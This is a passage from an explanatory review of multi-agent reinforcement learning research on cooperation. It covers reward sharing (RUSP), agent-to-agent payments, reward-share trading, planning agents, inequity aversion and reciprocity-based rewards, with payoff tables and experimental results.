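During training, each match had a 10% chance of ending after every round, so matches lasted ten rounds on average. Test matches lasted exactly ten rounds. Each agent could see both players' previous moves and the current round number. By the formula for grim trigger, a 50% chance of another round is enough to support cooperation with these payoffs, and the chance in training was 90%. Selfish agents could therefore have kept each other cooperating, but they learned to always defect.

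Agents trained with RUSP cooperated with each other. Baker also matched them with a program that always cooperated and one that always defected, and the agents defected more often against the defector. The second result matters more because two unconditional cooperators would also have done well together. Each result is an average over ten training runs. Agents reached cooperation sooner when σ_max was higher, and their reciprocity was less stable when they trained without noise.

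Baker also varied how evenly the members of a pair shared rewards. When they shared almost equally and there was no noise, reciprocity never appeared. An agent then knows whether it is in a pair, so it can cooperate if it is and defect if it is alone, without considering what its partner does. The language models that Piche and colleagues trained on summed rewards had even less reason to consider their partner's behavior, because they were always in a pair.

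The test for reciprocity in this comparison was lenient. An agent passed if it defected at least once more in ten rounds against the constant defector than against the constant cooperator. This makes the complete failure of equal sharing more striking, but it also means some agents that passed may have been easy to exploit.

Further experiments changed what the two agents knew. In the table, a "reading" is the noisy weight that an agent sees.

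| Noise during training | With each other | Against a constant defector |
|---|---|---|
| Separate noise levels and separate readings | Cooperate | Punish it |
| Same noise level but separate readings | Cooperate | Punish it less, and often keep cooperating |
| Same noise level and same readings | Defect | No reciprocity |

If both agents have the same readings, A can't learn anything about their relationship from B's move. Noise alone was therefore not enough, and one agent had to know something that the other could learn only from its moves.

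Reciprocity was also much less stable when agents did not train against earlier versions of themselves. In the standard set-up, each agent had a 10% chance of being replaced by an earlier version of itself in any training game. A likely reason for the difference is the drift that undermines tit-for-tat in evolutionary models. Earlier versions bring some defection back into training, so agents still benefit from being able to punish it.

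These tests with two fixed programs can't show how an agent would treat a partner that is harder to recognise than one that always defects, such as one that defects once by accident or an extortioner that cooperates just often enough to keep its partner cooperating. They also don't show whether a selfish agent that kept learning would come to cooperate with an agent trained by RUSP. Baker mentions the danger of endless retaliation after an error but didn't measure how forgiving the agents were.

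### Reputation among three agents

To look for indirect reciprocity, Baker trained groups of three agents. In each round, two agents chosen at random played the prisoner's dilemma, and all three could see the moves. Matches lasted 20 rounds on average. Each agent had a random string of numbers as a name, so the others could tell who had done what.

In the first test, a program that always cooperated or always defected took one of the three places. The agent under test sat out until the last round and then met this program for the first time. The agent defected much more often against the defector than against the cooperator, so it must have used what it had seen the program do to another player. Neither selfish agents nor agents trained with random sharing but no noise learned to do this.

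In the second, harder test, agent A first played a few rounds with another trained agent, B. B then played against a constant defector, and finally A played against both of them. A should have cooperated with B and defected against the defector. It did cooperate more with B than with the defector, by up to 60% in some runs, but the results were far from perfect. Only agents that had trained with noise, and with earlier versions as a large share of their partners, learned to distinguish between the two at all.

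Part of the difficulty may be that, if B reciprocates, A sees B defect against the defector. To keep trusting B, A has to treat that defection as justified. Stern-judging solves this problem with an explicit rule, whereas Baker's agents had to learn a solution from rewards alone.

Baker later allowed some weights to be negative, so that an agent could gain from another's losses. Reputation then emerged much more stably. The paper mentions this only briefly and gives no data, but the result makes sense because an agent that might be dealing with an enemy has more to gain from watching how others behave.

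### Forming teams

In the game Prisoner's Buddy, five agents try to find partners. In each round, an agent either chooses one other agent or sits out. Two agents that choose each other get 2 points each. If A chooses B but B doesn't choose A, A loses 2 points and B gains 1. Sitting out earns nothing by itself. Between scoring rounds, the agents get four practice turns in which they can signal their choices without losing points.

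Selfish agents formed no teams and earned nothing. Agents trained with RUSP formed pairs, which often lasted for most of the match. Noise made these pairs more stable, and so did dividing agents into separate reward-sharing groups during training instead of having every agent share rewards with every other.

In a single round, an agent gains from being chosen by a second agent rather than from betraying its partner, although the game is meant to include a temptation to betray. When A and B choose each other, A gets 2 points. If A leaves B for C while B still chooses A, A gets 3 points, 2 from the new partnership and 1 from B's unreturned choice. But A would also get 3 by staying with B while C chose A. The lasting pairs may therefore be better evidence of the agents' ability to coordinate than of their loyalty.

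Oasis was a more demanding test, in which three simulated bodies moved around an area with one food source. Each agent lost 1 unit of health per step, and the food supplied between 2.1 and 2.7 units per step, enough for two agents but not for three. Agents could also attack one another. They earned 1 point for each step they survived and lost 100 points when they died, after which they were out of play for 100 steps.

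Selfish agents fought one another, and the deaths were spread fairly evenly among the three. Agents trained with RUSP earned more and died less often. In the groups trained with the most noise, a single agent suffered up to 90% of the deaths in a game, which suggests that the other two had formed an alliance and were cooperating to keep it away from the food.

The alliances were also weaker than the game allowed. When Baker trained two agents as a permanent team against the third, the pair consistently controlled the food and earned more than agents trained with RUSP. Learning was slow too. Every 1,000 training iterations in Oasis took about 3.8 million games, and the experiment ran for roughly half a day on 8 graphics processors and 2,000 ordinary ones. OpenAI could afford that for Oasis, which had only three agents and a handful of possible actions.

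RUSP also raised the group's total reward in Clean Up and Harvest, the river and orchard games, to about the level of earlier methods. Random sharing was enough to do this, and adding noise made no difference. The experiments measured only total reward and didn't include a partner that refused to clean or took too many apples. They are evidence that RUSP can produce cooperation in longer games, but not that the cooperation was conditional.

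Baker concludes that the method is "not a silver bullet". All of these groups were small, and in a larger group it is harder for an agent to tell whose actions led to its reward. Baker suggests increasing the amount of sharing gradually, as OpenAI Five did with team spirit.

### Little follow-up

Six years later, no one seems to have independently replicated the reputation and team experiments or trained a language model with RUSP. Piche and colleagues did get language models to reciprocate, but with a different method. RUSP could in principle be used on a language model, since the prompt could include an estimate of how much the model's reward depends on its partner's. It is unclear whether a model trained this way would still reciprocate once the prompt states that no reward is shared.

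Du and colleagues briefly describe RUSP in their review and list it under contracts, beside reward exchange. The contract label fits only training, because no agent owes another anything during the test.

Researchers have continued to study agents with fixed preferences. Wei (2026), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, combined a weight on others' rewards with a preference for equality. In two sequential social dilemmas, these agents earned more in total, and their rewards were more equal, than selfish agents or agents that only disliked inequality. Mohamed and colleagues also kept each agent's preferences fixed, but removed its access to others' rewards. Both projects aimed to make groups more productive and fairer, not to teach an agent to recognise a partner that won't cooperate.

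Future work on RUSP will need tests that separate the two goals, which an overall score may not do. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) analysed entries to a contest based on Melting Pot and found that the top entries were more likely to score highly in situations that didn't require prosocial abilities. Some lower-scoring agents were better at cooperating. Matching an agent against a constant defector and then a constant cooperator is a much cruder test, but it measures whether the agent adjusts its cooperation to its partner.

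## What happens when agents can pay one another to cooperate?

If agent A gives agent B a standing share of its reward, such as 30%, B receives that share whether it cooperates or defects. A payment for behaviour depends on what B does. For example, A might promise B 2 points for each round in which B cooperates and nothing for the other rounds. B's cooperation may still be unconditional, because if B earns enough by cooperating, it will cooperate even with a partner that defects.

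### Buying cooperation without returning it

Suppose only A gives up part of its reward in the running game, where cooperating costs an agent 1 point and gives its partner 3. (This calculation is an illustration and doesn't come from the literature.) If B receives a share t of A's reward, it gets back 3t of the 3 points it gives A by cooperating, so B gains by cooperating when t is above 1/3. But A receives none of B's reward, so A still loses by cooperating. The table gives the payoffs for t = 0.4, with A's payoff first.

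| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 1.8, 4.2 | 0, 4 |
| A defects | 2.4, 1.6 | 0.6, 1.4 |

B does best to cooperate and A does best to defect, so they end up with 2.4 and 1.6. Each gets more than the 1 point it would earn from mutual defection without a transfer, but the total is 4 instead of 6.

A would keep more points if it paid B for cooperating instead of giving B a share of its reward. With a share, A has to give up a third of its 4 points, which leaves it about 2.67. If it instead promises B slightly more than 1 point for cooperating, it keeps almost 3. A gives up more with a share because B also receives a third of the point that A would have earned without B's help.

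B can make the same promise to A. If each offers the other slightly more than 1 point for cooperating, both cooperate, the payments cancel out and each ends up with 3. But agents that can make binding promises don't always reach a deal like this. Jackson and Wilkie (2005), in *Endogenous games and mechanisms*, studied games in which players can make binding offers before play, with payments that depend on what the players then do. They showed that players sometimes fail to reach the highest combined payoff, even when everyone knows everything about the game and contracts cost nothing.

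But an agent can also use a promise of payment to exploit its partner. Suppose the lone defector's payoff in the running example were 5 instead of 4. A could then defect, pay B slightly more than 1 point to cooperate, and keep almost 4, more than the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation. B can't block this with an offer of its own, because A can promise to return whatever B pays. B could do the same to A, so a stable deal would have to give each of them about 4 points, but they have at most 6 to divide. With the original payoffs, the scheme would leave A with slightly less than 3, so A has no reason to abandon mutual cooperation.

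### Why agents find it hard to learn to pay

In 2020, two groups of researchers published experiments with agents that could reward one another. Lupu and Precup (2020), in *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, put ten agents in an orchard like the one in Commons Harvest and gave each a gifting beam, which split a reward of 1 among all the agents within its range. The agents could also tag one another with a laser, which removed the target for 25 steps. The researchers compared three rules for gifts:

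- Under the zero-sum rule, the giver lost as much as the others received.
- Under the fixed-budget rule, each agent had 40 points per game that it could only give away.
- Under the replenishable-budget rule, an agent earned one such point for every two apples it picked.

Agents that couldn't give gifts learned to pick greedily and stripped the trees. They recovered only after learning to tag one another often enough to reduce the number of pickers. Agents with either kind of budget went through the same collapse. The zero-sum agents mostly avoided it and reached their best performance almost 2,000 training games earlier.

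Generosity was only part of the reason. Agents sometimes act at random during training, so a zero-sum agent would occasionally give a gift by accident and lose a point if anyone was in range. Lupu and Precup believe that the agents learned to tag whoever was nearby to avoid this loss, and so were already good at tagging when apples became scarce. When the researchers disabled both beams, the zero-sum agents picked more sustainably than the others for part of training, which suggests that gifts had also encouraged restraint. But these agents also became greedy in the end.

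The agents eventually stopped giving under all three rules, because each did better by taking gifts and spending its own time on apples. They all looked alike, so a giver couldn't tell which ones took without giving. Lupu and Precup suggest giving agents identifiers, but note that learning a separate gifting policy for every partner would be impractical in large groups.

*Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (2021) used gifts more narrowly, to steer selfish learners towards the better outcome in games with several equilibria. Gifts during training make cooperation less risky to try. That could help in a stag hunt, but a single round of the prisoner's dilemma has no cooperative equilibrium for the agents to find.

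Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, identified a problem of timing. If A pays B for cooperating, B changes its behaviour only after learning from the payments, usually over many games. In the game in which A pays, it sees the cost and no benefit, so ordinary reinforcement learning discourages it from paying. Their method, Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO), gives each agent a separate function that sets its payments. Training repeats four steps:

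1. The agents play a game and pay one another according to what each of them does.
2. Each agent updates its policy, counting the payments it received as part of its reward.
3. The agents play again with their new policies.
4. Each agent adjusts its payment function to raise what it earns from the second game itself, minus a charge for the payments it made in the first.

This is a form of opponent shaping, in which an agent takes into account how its actions change what another agent learns or does.

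In one test, a game called Escape Room, an agent has to pull a lever, losing 1 point, before another can leave through a door and earn 10. Selfish learners never solved it. Learners with an added gift action sometimes did, but their results varied widely between runs. Two LIO agents came close to the maximum total of 9. In a two-agent version of Clean Up, one LIO agent learned to clean the river while the other picked nearly all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. Pairs of LIO agents also learned to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, and Yang and colleagues proved that an idealised version of the method leads to mutual cooperation there.

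The result was different when only one agent could pay. When paired with an ordinary selfish learner, a LIO agent paid its partner to cooperate and defected itself, as A does in the one-sided example. Nothing in the method favours exploitation, but the ordinary learner could not pay for cooperation in return.

LIO also accounts for payments less fully than a real transfer requires. The charge in step four affects how much an agent chooses to pay, but the agent's policy learns from a reward that leaves the charge out. An owner who had to fund the payments would want that reward to include them.

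### Trading shares

In *Learning to Participate through Trading of Reward Shares*, Kölle, Matheis and colleagues (2023) let agents trade standing shares in each other's rewards. They used a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent that cooperates loses 1 point and its partner gains 2.

| Rule for sharing | What two agents learned |
|---|---|
| No sharing | To defect |
| The game always splits rewards equally | To cooperate |
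| In each round, the game splits rewards equally if both agents choose to share | To defect |
| Agents can trade shares, in blocks of 50% or 10%, if both want the trade | To cooperate |

The difference between the last two rules is probably commitment. When agents choose again each round whether to share, an agent about to defect can decline. A traded share stays with its new holder until both agents want to trade it back, so neither can withdraw alone.

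The agents were slow to learn to trade, and with 50% blocks they first drifted into mutual defection. With 10% blocks, they settled at keeping about 40% of their own rewards. They could have kept two thirds, according to the formula for the self-interest level, s*.

Kölle and colleagues also tried a version of Clean Up in which two agents each proposed, before the game, what share of their reward to keep. The higher proposal applied to both. The agents divided the work and earned more, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the improvement would last.

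Kölle and colleagues argue that shares, unlike incentive payments, give agents no clear way to exploit one another. This seems to depend on their trading rules, under which two agents always swap equal shares. If A could sell B a 40% share without buying one in return, B would cooperate and A would defect, as in the one-sided example.

### Letting an outsider pay

A separate planning agent can make the payments instead. *Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor, 2018) added one that watches two selfish learners and gives each a reward or penalty of up to 3 points. Like LIO, the planner anticipates how the learners will change, but it tries to maximise their total reward instead of its own.

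The prisoner's dilemma in this experiment had the same payoffs as the running game. The table shows how likely both agents were to cooperate at the end of training.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planner | 0.004% | 3.7% | 0.004% |
| Planner active | 98.7% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| After 4,000 further games without the planner | 0.48% | 53.8% | 99.6% |
| Planner that can only redistribute points | 91.4% | 98.9% | 69.2% |

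The planner started by rewarding cooperation. Once the agents usually cooperated, penalizing defection took fewer interventions than rewarding cooperation, because defection was rare. The total amount the planner added to or took from the agents' rewards per game fell towards zero. When the researchers switched the planner off, the agents went back to defecting in the prisoner's dilemma, but they kept cooperating in the stag hunt, where mutual cooperation is an equilibrium.

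These learners couldn't have become conditional cooperators, because each could adjust only its probability of cooperating and couldn't react to what its partner had done. Only the planner's rewards and penalties were conditional.

The planner also needed a lot of information. In the main experiments, it had access to the learners' internal parameters and exact expected rewards. When it had to estimate expected rewards from play, mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell to 61%. Baumann and colleagues note that agents may have reasons to hide their inner workings, and suggest that a planner could infer how they work from their actions.

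The method did less well in Coins, a longer two-player game that Baumann (2022) used to test it in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*. Even after 250,000 games, cooperation varied widely between the five training runs and was never complete. In one run, a learner did worse than it would have if both learners had taken every coin they could.

### When rewards change size

Many payment methods rely on amounts that a designer has set in advance. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, show why this is fragile. One of the methods they examine, MATE, has agents exchange tokens of a fixed value, x. In the prisoner's dilemma, the exchange adds 2x to each agent's payoff if both cooperate. If only one cooperates, x moves from the defector to the cooperator. Cooperating is then the best choice whatever the partner does only if

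x ≥ max(P − S, (T − R)/3).

In the running game, a token of 1 is just enough. If the owners measure the same results in smaller units, so that every reward is ten times as large, the dilemma stays the same but a token of 1 becomes too small to matter.

| A's payoff with a token of 1 | Original rewards | Rewards ten times as large |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates with a cooperator | 5 | 32 |
| A defects against a cooperator | 3 | 39 |
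| A cooperates with a defector | 1 | 1 |
| A defects against a defector | 1 | 10 |

Altmann and colleagues propose a method called DRIVE, which bases payments on the differences between agents' rewards. If agent A's latest result is at least as good as it expected, A reports its reward to agent B. B replies with its own recent average reward minus A's reward. A adds this difference to its reward, and B subtracts it from its own.

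Suppose A has been defecting against a cooperative B for some time. A reports 4, B's average is 0, and B replies with −4. A's reward drops to 0 and B's rises to 4, swapping their payoffs. With these swaps, an agent earns 3 by cooperating and 0 by defecting if its partner cooperates, and 4 by cooperating and 1 by defecting if its partner defects. Multiplying all the rewards by ten would not change which choice earns more.

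The full swap happens only if A keeps exploiting B, because B's reply depends on B's average. If A defects once after a long run of mutual cooperation, B's average is still about 3, so B replies with about −1. A ends up with about 3, roughly what it would have earned by cooperating. The method therefore tolerates accidents but does little to deter an occasional defection.

Altmann and colleagues tested DRIVE in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in Coins with two and four agents, and in an orchard with twelve. When rewards stayed the same, DRIVE and MATE did about equally well in Coins and the orchard. The researchers then made rewards rise steadily, decay, jump in steps or fluctuate during training. The first three changes barely affected DRIVE. When rewards fluctuated, cooperation dipped as they neared zero but soon recovered. MATE continued to perform well only in the orchard with steadily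 rising rewards, and in some other cases it did worse than selfish learners that made no payments. LIO still performed well in four-player Coins but deteriorated elsewhere because the payment sizes it learns are tied to the original reward scale.

All these tests changed everyone's rewards in the same way. If only A's owner switched to smaller units, DRIVE would compare rewards on different scales and could penalise A for cooperating.

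### Collecting payments without earning them

An agent that pays for good behaviour has to recognise it. Yang and colleagues tested whether their apple picker in Clean Up could do this by pairing it with three scripted partners. One cleaned the river, another fired its cleaning beam but missed the waste, and the last moved about in the river without cleaning. For much of training, the picker paid significantly more for successful cleaning than for a miss. After about 40,000 games, it was also paying for misses. By then its training partner almost always cleaned properly, so the picker may have stopped telling the two apart because it rarely saw a miss.

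Results from Escape Room suggest that payments stay accurate if agents try other actions often enough that the payer continues to see bad behaviour. Baker's agents similarly needed partners that sometimes defected. The drawback of trying other actions is that some of them will be harmful.

An agent that accurately detects the behavior it pays for can still reward the wrong thing. Suppose A pays B whenever B delays a job that would use their shared computing budget. B could fill the queue with jobs its owner doesn't need, then collect payments for delaying them. To prevent this, A would have to pay for the computing time A actually gained, which is harder to measure than whether B waited.

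DRIVE depends on agents to report honestly, even when they defect. If A and B both cooperate and B replies with −2 instead of 0, A's reward falls to 1 and B's rises to 5. A defector can also stay silent about its gains. In the two-player example given by Altmann and colleagues, the silent defector keeps the whole temptation payoff and its partner gets nothing. They argue that silence still isn't worthwhile in the long run, because the agent gives up the benefits of the exchange. They suggest random audits and redundant checks, but leave them to future work.

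Recipients may need protection too. LIO agents can't refuse a payment, so whoever sets the payments can steer what they learn. Yang and colleagues suggest that a more capable agent might accept only some payments, depending on how the payer behaves. Such an agent could refuse payments from a partner that rewards cooperation but never cooperates itself.

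## Can fairness and reciprocity be built into an agent's reward?

An agent that gives a fixed weight to its partner's points values them equally whether the partner is cooperating or exploiting it. Its designer could instead make that weight depend on which of the two is doing better, or reward the agent for treating its partner as the partner has treated it.

### A penalty for unequal results

Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*, proposed a formula for people who dislike unequal results, a preference known as inequity aversion. With two players, such a person values an outcome at

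own payoff − α × (points behind the partner) − β × (points ahead of the partner).

Only one penalty can apply at a time. Fehr and Schmidt assume that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead, so β is never larger than α. They also keep β between 0 and 1. At β = 0.5, a person who is ahead doesn't care whether they keep a dollar or give it to the other player. At β = 1, they would throw a dollar away just to reduce their lead, which seems implausible. α has no upper limit. At α = 4, a person who is behind would give up a dollar to make the other player lose $1.25.

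Applied to the running game, the formula gives agent A these values:

| | Points (A, B) | Value to A | Value if α = β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Only A defects | 4, 0 | 4 − 4β | 2 |
| Only A cooperates | 0, 4 | −4α | −2 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |

If B cooperates, A does best to cooperate when 3 > 4 − 4β, that is, when β > 1/4. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and at most 0 by cooperating, so it defects whatever its weights are. With β > 1/4, A is therefore a conditional cooperator even in a single round.

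However, the agents choose at the same time, so A has to act on what it expects B to do. If both have β above 1/4, the prisoner's dilemma has become a stag hunt. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, and the agents' beliefs about each other decide which one they reach. A should cooperate only if it thinks the chance that B will cooperate is at least

(1 + 4α)/(4α + 4β).

With both weights at 0.5, A has to be 75% confident that the other agent will cooperate before it cooperates itself. If α rises to 2, A has to be 90% confident, because being exploited lowers its reward more. Under Fehr and Schmidt's limits on the weights, the threshold is always above 62.5%, so two agents that each give the other a 50% chance of cooperating will both defect.

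A single selfish agent can also stop a group from cooperating. In the symmetrical three-player version of the game, an agent that cooperates loses 1 point and gives each of the others 1.5. For larger groups, the formula averages each penalty over the other players, and three agents with β above 0.4 can keep one another cooperating. But if C is selfish and defects while A and B cooperate, A and B get 1.5 points each and C gets 4. If A defects too, A and C get 2.5 each and B gets nothing. A therefore gains a point by defecting. It also goes from 2.5 points behind C to 2.5 points ahead of B, and its penalty for being ahead is no larger than its penalty for being behind. So A defects, and B does the same. Fehr and Schmidt found this effect in public-goods games, where under some conditions one selfish player leads everyone else to contribute nothing, however much they care about equality.

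### Inequity aversion in learning agents

In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) gave this preference to agents in groups of five. The agents played Clean Up (the river game) and Harvest (an orchard game). In both, an agent could give up 1 point to fine another agent 50. The researchers compared agents' running totals, in which older rewards gradually faded, because agents pick apples at different moments and comparing their rewards at each step would make little sense. Every agent could see everyone's total.

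The two penalties worked in different games:

| | Clean Up | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for being ahead | Large improvement, if most of the group has it | Small improvement when all five have it |
| Penalty for being behind | No improvement | Large improvement, even when only one of the five has it |

In Clean Up, an agent that is ahead can reduce its penalty by cleaning, because cleaning makes apples grow for the others. In groups with this penalty, two agents came to clean consistently. In Harvest, an agent with a penalty for being behind learned to fine the greedy pickers. One such agent was enough to make the group harvest sustainably, but the group lost a large part of its harvest to fines.

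The benefit disappeared when the researchers delayed the penalties. Much of it therefore seems to come from the penalty arriving almost at once, whereas a selfish agent that strips a tree sees the harm only much later.

Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that agents with a penalty for being ahead are "quite exploitable", because the method needs nearly every agent in the group to have that penalty. They also tested aversion to being ahead or behind in simple games for two agents in separate rooms. Agents that disliked being ahead pressed a button that sent their own apples to the other room. Agents that disliked being behind pressed one that removed a richer partner's apples, although they gained nothing by it. A preference for equality can make an agent generous or destructive, depending on the weights given to being ahead and being behind.

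### When equal results are the wrong target

The destructive side matters most when agents differ in ability or opportunity. In the unequal prisoner's dilemma from the discussion of reward transfer, A's payoffs are three times as large as B's, so mutual cooperation gives A 9 points and B 3. If B dislikes inequality, this 6-point gap lowers its reward even though A is cooperating fully. If B defects while A cooperates, B gets 4 points and A gets 0. B gains a point and is 4 points ahead instead of 6 behind, so it defects for any weights that Fehr and Schmidt allow.

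Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, propose three corrections:

- Each agent's running total is rescaled to its own range, with 0 for its lowest total so far and 1 for its highest. In the example, 9 points out of a possible 12 and 3 out of a possible 4 both become 0.75, so mutual cooperation no longer looks unfair to B.
- Agents whose actions affect others more receive larger penalties for inequality.
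- Agents exchange totals only with those they can see, and pass on their latest estimates for the rest. This removes the need for every agent to know everyone's rewards at all times.

The researchers tested these changes in Coins and in a ten-agent version of Harvest. In one version of Coins, a low-reward agent earned 0.5 per coin and a high-reward agent earned 1.5. The high-reward agent lost 3 when the other took its coin, while the low-reward agent lost only 1. Selfish learners took coins of both colours and earned about zero on average. Ordinary inequity aversion led to some cooperation. With these changes, both agents learned to collect only their own coins.

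In Harvest, five agents earned 0.5 per apple and five earned 1.5. Ordinary inequity aversion penalised the low-reward agents so heavily that they stopped moving, and the others took the remaining apples. A related method, which penalises any departure from an equal split, led the low-reward agents to aim their beams at the high-reward ones. A hit removed the target for 25 steps, which narrowed the gap. With the corrected version, the low-reward agents stopped targeting the others, and the group harvested more sustainably.

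Demir and colleagues made all three changes together, so we can't tell how much each one contributed. They also set the penalty weights by hand for each type of agent. In Coins, the corrected form of inequity aversion multiplied the penalties by 4 for the low-reward agent and by 12 for the high-reward one. Different owners might not agree on these weights. An agent could also overstate its best past result to make its current one look poor. Every agent in these tests had the same kind of preference, so the results don't show how the corrected agents would treat a partner rewarded only for its own apples.

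### Combining altruism and fairness

For two agents with positive rewards, the rule that Wei uses to combine altruism with fairness is

(s × own^ρ + (1 − s) × partner's^ρ)^(1/ρ).

Here s weights the agent's own reward, as the retained share does. When ρ is 1, the rule is ordinary reward sharing. As ρ falls, unequal results count for less than equal ones with the same total. Wei set s to 0.3 in both test games, with ρ at 0.2 in Clean Up and 0.6 in Harvest. The next table applies these settings to the game in our running example, which Wei did not study.

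| Value to A when s = 0.3 | ρ = 1 | ρ = 0.6 | ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Only A defects | 1.2 | 0.54 | 0.01 |
| Only A cooperates | 2.8 | 2.21 | 0.67 |
| Both defect | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At ρ = 1 and ρ = 0.6, A does best to cooperate even with a defector. At ρ = 0.2, it does best to cooperate with a cooperator and defect against a defector. The switch happens at about ρ = 0.26. A designer could therefore turn an unconditional cooperator into a conditional one by lowering ρ, without changing how much weight the agent gives its partner.

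Wei trained pairs of agents ten times with each method in a hard version of Clean Up, where cleaning failed half the time. Both agents learned to clean in nine runs with the combined rule and in two with ordinary inequity aversion. When agents were trained on their own reward or on the pair's average, one always cleaned while the other picked apples. The pair's total reward per step was 0.31 with the combined rule, 0.18 with the average reward, 0.14 with inequity aversion and 0.12 with selfish training. In Harvest, the totals were 0.72, 0.58, 0.43 and 0.49, in the same order, but Wei used only one random seed for that comparison.

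In Clean Up, agents cleaned more when Wei put more weight on their partner's reward, and they divided the cleaning more evenly when Wei gave them a stronger preference for equality. Wei reports that the agents tended not to punish free riders.

### Rewarding an agent for reciprocating

An agent with a preference for equality reciprocates only as a side effect. Baker's agents, trained with random reward sharing, also had to discover reciprocity for themselves. Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, instead rewarded it directly. They trained selfish agents, which they called innovators, alongside "imitators". An imitator earned its normal reward minus a penalty proportional to

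(own niceness − innovator's niceness)².

An agent's niceness measures how much its recent actions have helped others, with older actions counting for less. In one version, the researchers defined it by hand for each game, such as the amount of waste the agent had removed from the river. In the other, a neural network learned to predict how the innovator's actions would change the imitator's future reward. In Coins, this network gave an average score of −0.35 for taking the other player's coin and almost zero for everything else, which is roughly correct. An imitator loses reward for any mismatch with its partner's niceness, whether it is nicer or less nice.

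Groups of one innovator and four imitators did much better than selfish groups in both Clean Up and Harvest. In Clean Up, the innovator went to clean the river from time to time, and several imitators joined it. The innovator learned to do this from its own selfish reward, because when it stopped cleaning, the imitators stopped too. Groups whose imitators copied the innovator's individual moves without matching its niceness did no better than selfish groups.

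In Coins, imitators improved results but didn't reach the near-perfect cooperation of an earlier method that switched between a fully cooperative policy and a selfish one. Eccles and colleagues think their imitators' responses were less clear and so harder for a partner to learn from. The learned version also requires both agents to have the same actions and payoffs, because the imitator evaluates its own behaviour with a network trained on the innovator's behaviour.

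Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024), in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, developed agents called Reciprocators, which keep a running account with each partner. The method has three steps:

1. Estimate influence. One prediction of A's future reward takes B's latest action into account, and another leaves it out and so assumes B's usual behaviour. The difference is B's influence on A. The agent estimates its own influence on B in the same way.
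2. Update the balance. A adds B's influence on A and subtracts A's influence on B. A positive balance means that B has done more for A than A has done for B.
3. Reward repayment. A receives an extra reward equal to the balance multiplied by A's latest influence on B.

Suppose A and B have each cooperated half the time in the running game, and only the current round counts. B's cooperation is worth 3 points to A, which is 1.5 more than A gets from B on average, so B's influence is +1.5 when it cooperates and −1.5 when it defects. When the balance is +1.5, A gains an extra 2.25 by cooperating and loses 2.25 by defecting. When it is −1.5, A loses 2.25 by cooperating and gains 2.25 by defecting. These amounts are more than twice the 1 point that A gives up by cooperating.

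The predictions also use data from earlier games. If A updated them on the latest game alone, B could make bad behaviour look normal by repeating it.

Zhou and colleagues tested Reciprocators against selfish learners in a repeated prisoner's dilemma where each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. They also tested MFOS, an opponent-shaping method that learns over many training runs how to steer a partner's learning.

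| Agent paired with a selfish learner | Agent's score | Selfish learner's score |
|---|---|---|
| Another selfish learner | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| Reciprocator | −1.03 | −1.06 |
| MFOS | −0.65 | −1.88 |

The Reciprocator taught its partner to cooperate and barely exploited it, while MFOS exploited its partner heavily. An owner who cared only about the score would prefer MFOS. When the two methods played each other, MFOS scored slightly higher (−0.98 against −1.06), so the Reciprocator could still be exploited, but only slightly.

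In the game Coins, selfish learners that trained alongside a Reciprocator came to pick up mostly their own coins, and both agents earned positive rewards. MFOS did well against selfish learners mainly by reaching the coins first.

Reciprocators may treat a partner that always cooperates worse than one that occasionally defects. If B always cooperates, A learns to predict this, and B's estimated influence falls to zero. A's extra reward then fades, and A starts to defect like any selfish learner. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, this produced cycles in which the Reciprocator cooperated, gradually began to exploit its partner, and returned to cooperation after the partner began to defect. Reciprocators also need to see everyone's rewards, and the researchers chose the weight on the extra reward by hand.

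### Does the preference restrain a selfish partner?

Zhou and colleagues object that agents with preferences such as inequity aversion may do less harm themselves but cannot regulate less generous agents. This is true in a single simultaneous round of the running game, where a selfish B defects whatever A prefers. A's dislike of inequality protects it from exploitation only if A expects B to defect.

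Now suppose that A moves second and can see B's choice. If A's β is above 1/4, A answers cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection. A selfish B then gets 3 points by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it cooperates. Even if A might be selfish, B does best to cooperate as long as the chance that A dislikes inequality is above one third. A's preference is the same as in the earlier case, but B's payoff now depends on how A responds.

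The experiments fit this account. In Harvest, a single agent with a penalty for being behind restrained four selfish agents because it could fine them. In Clean Up, the penalty for being ahead made an agent clean more, but free riders could benefit from this without changing their behaviour. The imitators' effect on the innovator also depended on how they responded to it. Eccles and colleagues took an innovator that had learned to clean and continued training copies of it together without imitators. The copies soon became selfish again.

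For retaliation to restrain a partner, the partner must also understand it or learn from it. A partner with a fixed policy will keep defecting however clearly the agent retaliates, so the agent can only limit its own losses.

Inequity aversion can also lead an agent to punish a partner that has done nothing wrong, for example when the agent falls behind through bad luck. This is because it depends only on results. Fehr and Schmidt left intentions out to keep their model simple. An agent could instead reason about what its partner is trying to do. *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (2025) reports that such an agent outcompeted existing strategies in an evolutionary contest and sustained cooperation under a wider range of conditions, including different levels of noise. Morri and colleagues also model the partner, but their agent chooses between a cooperative and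 a hostile policy without any change to its reward.

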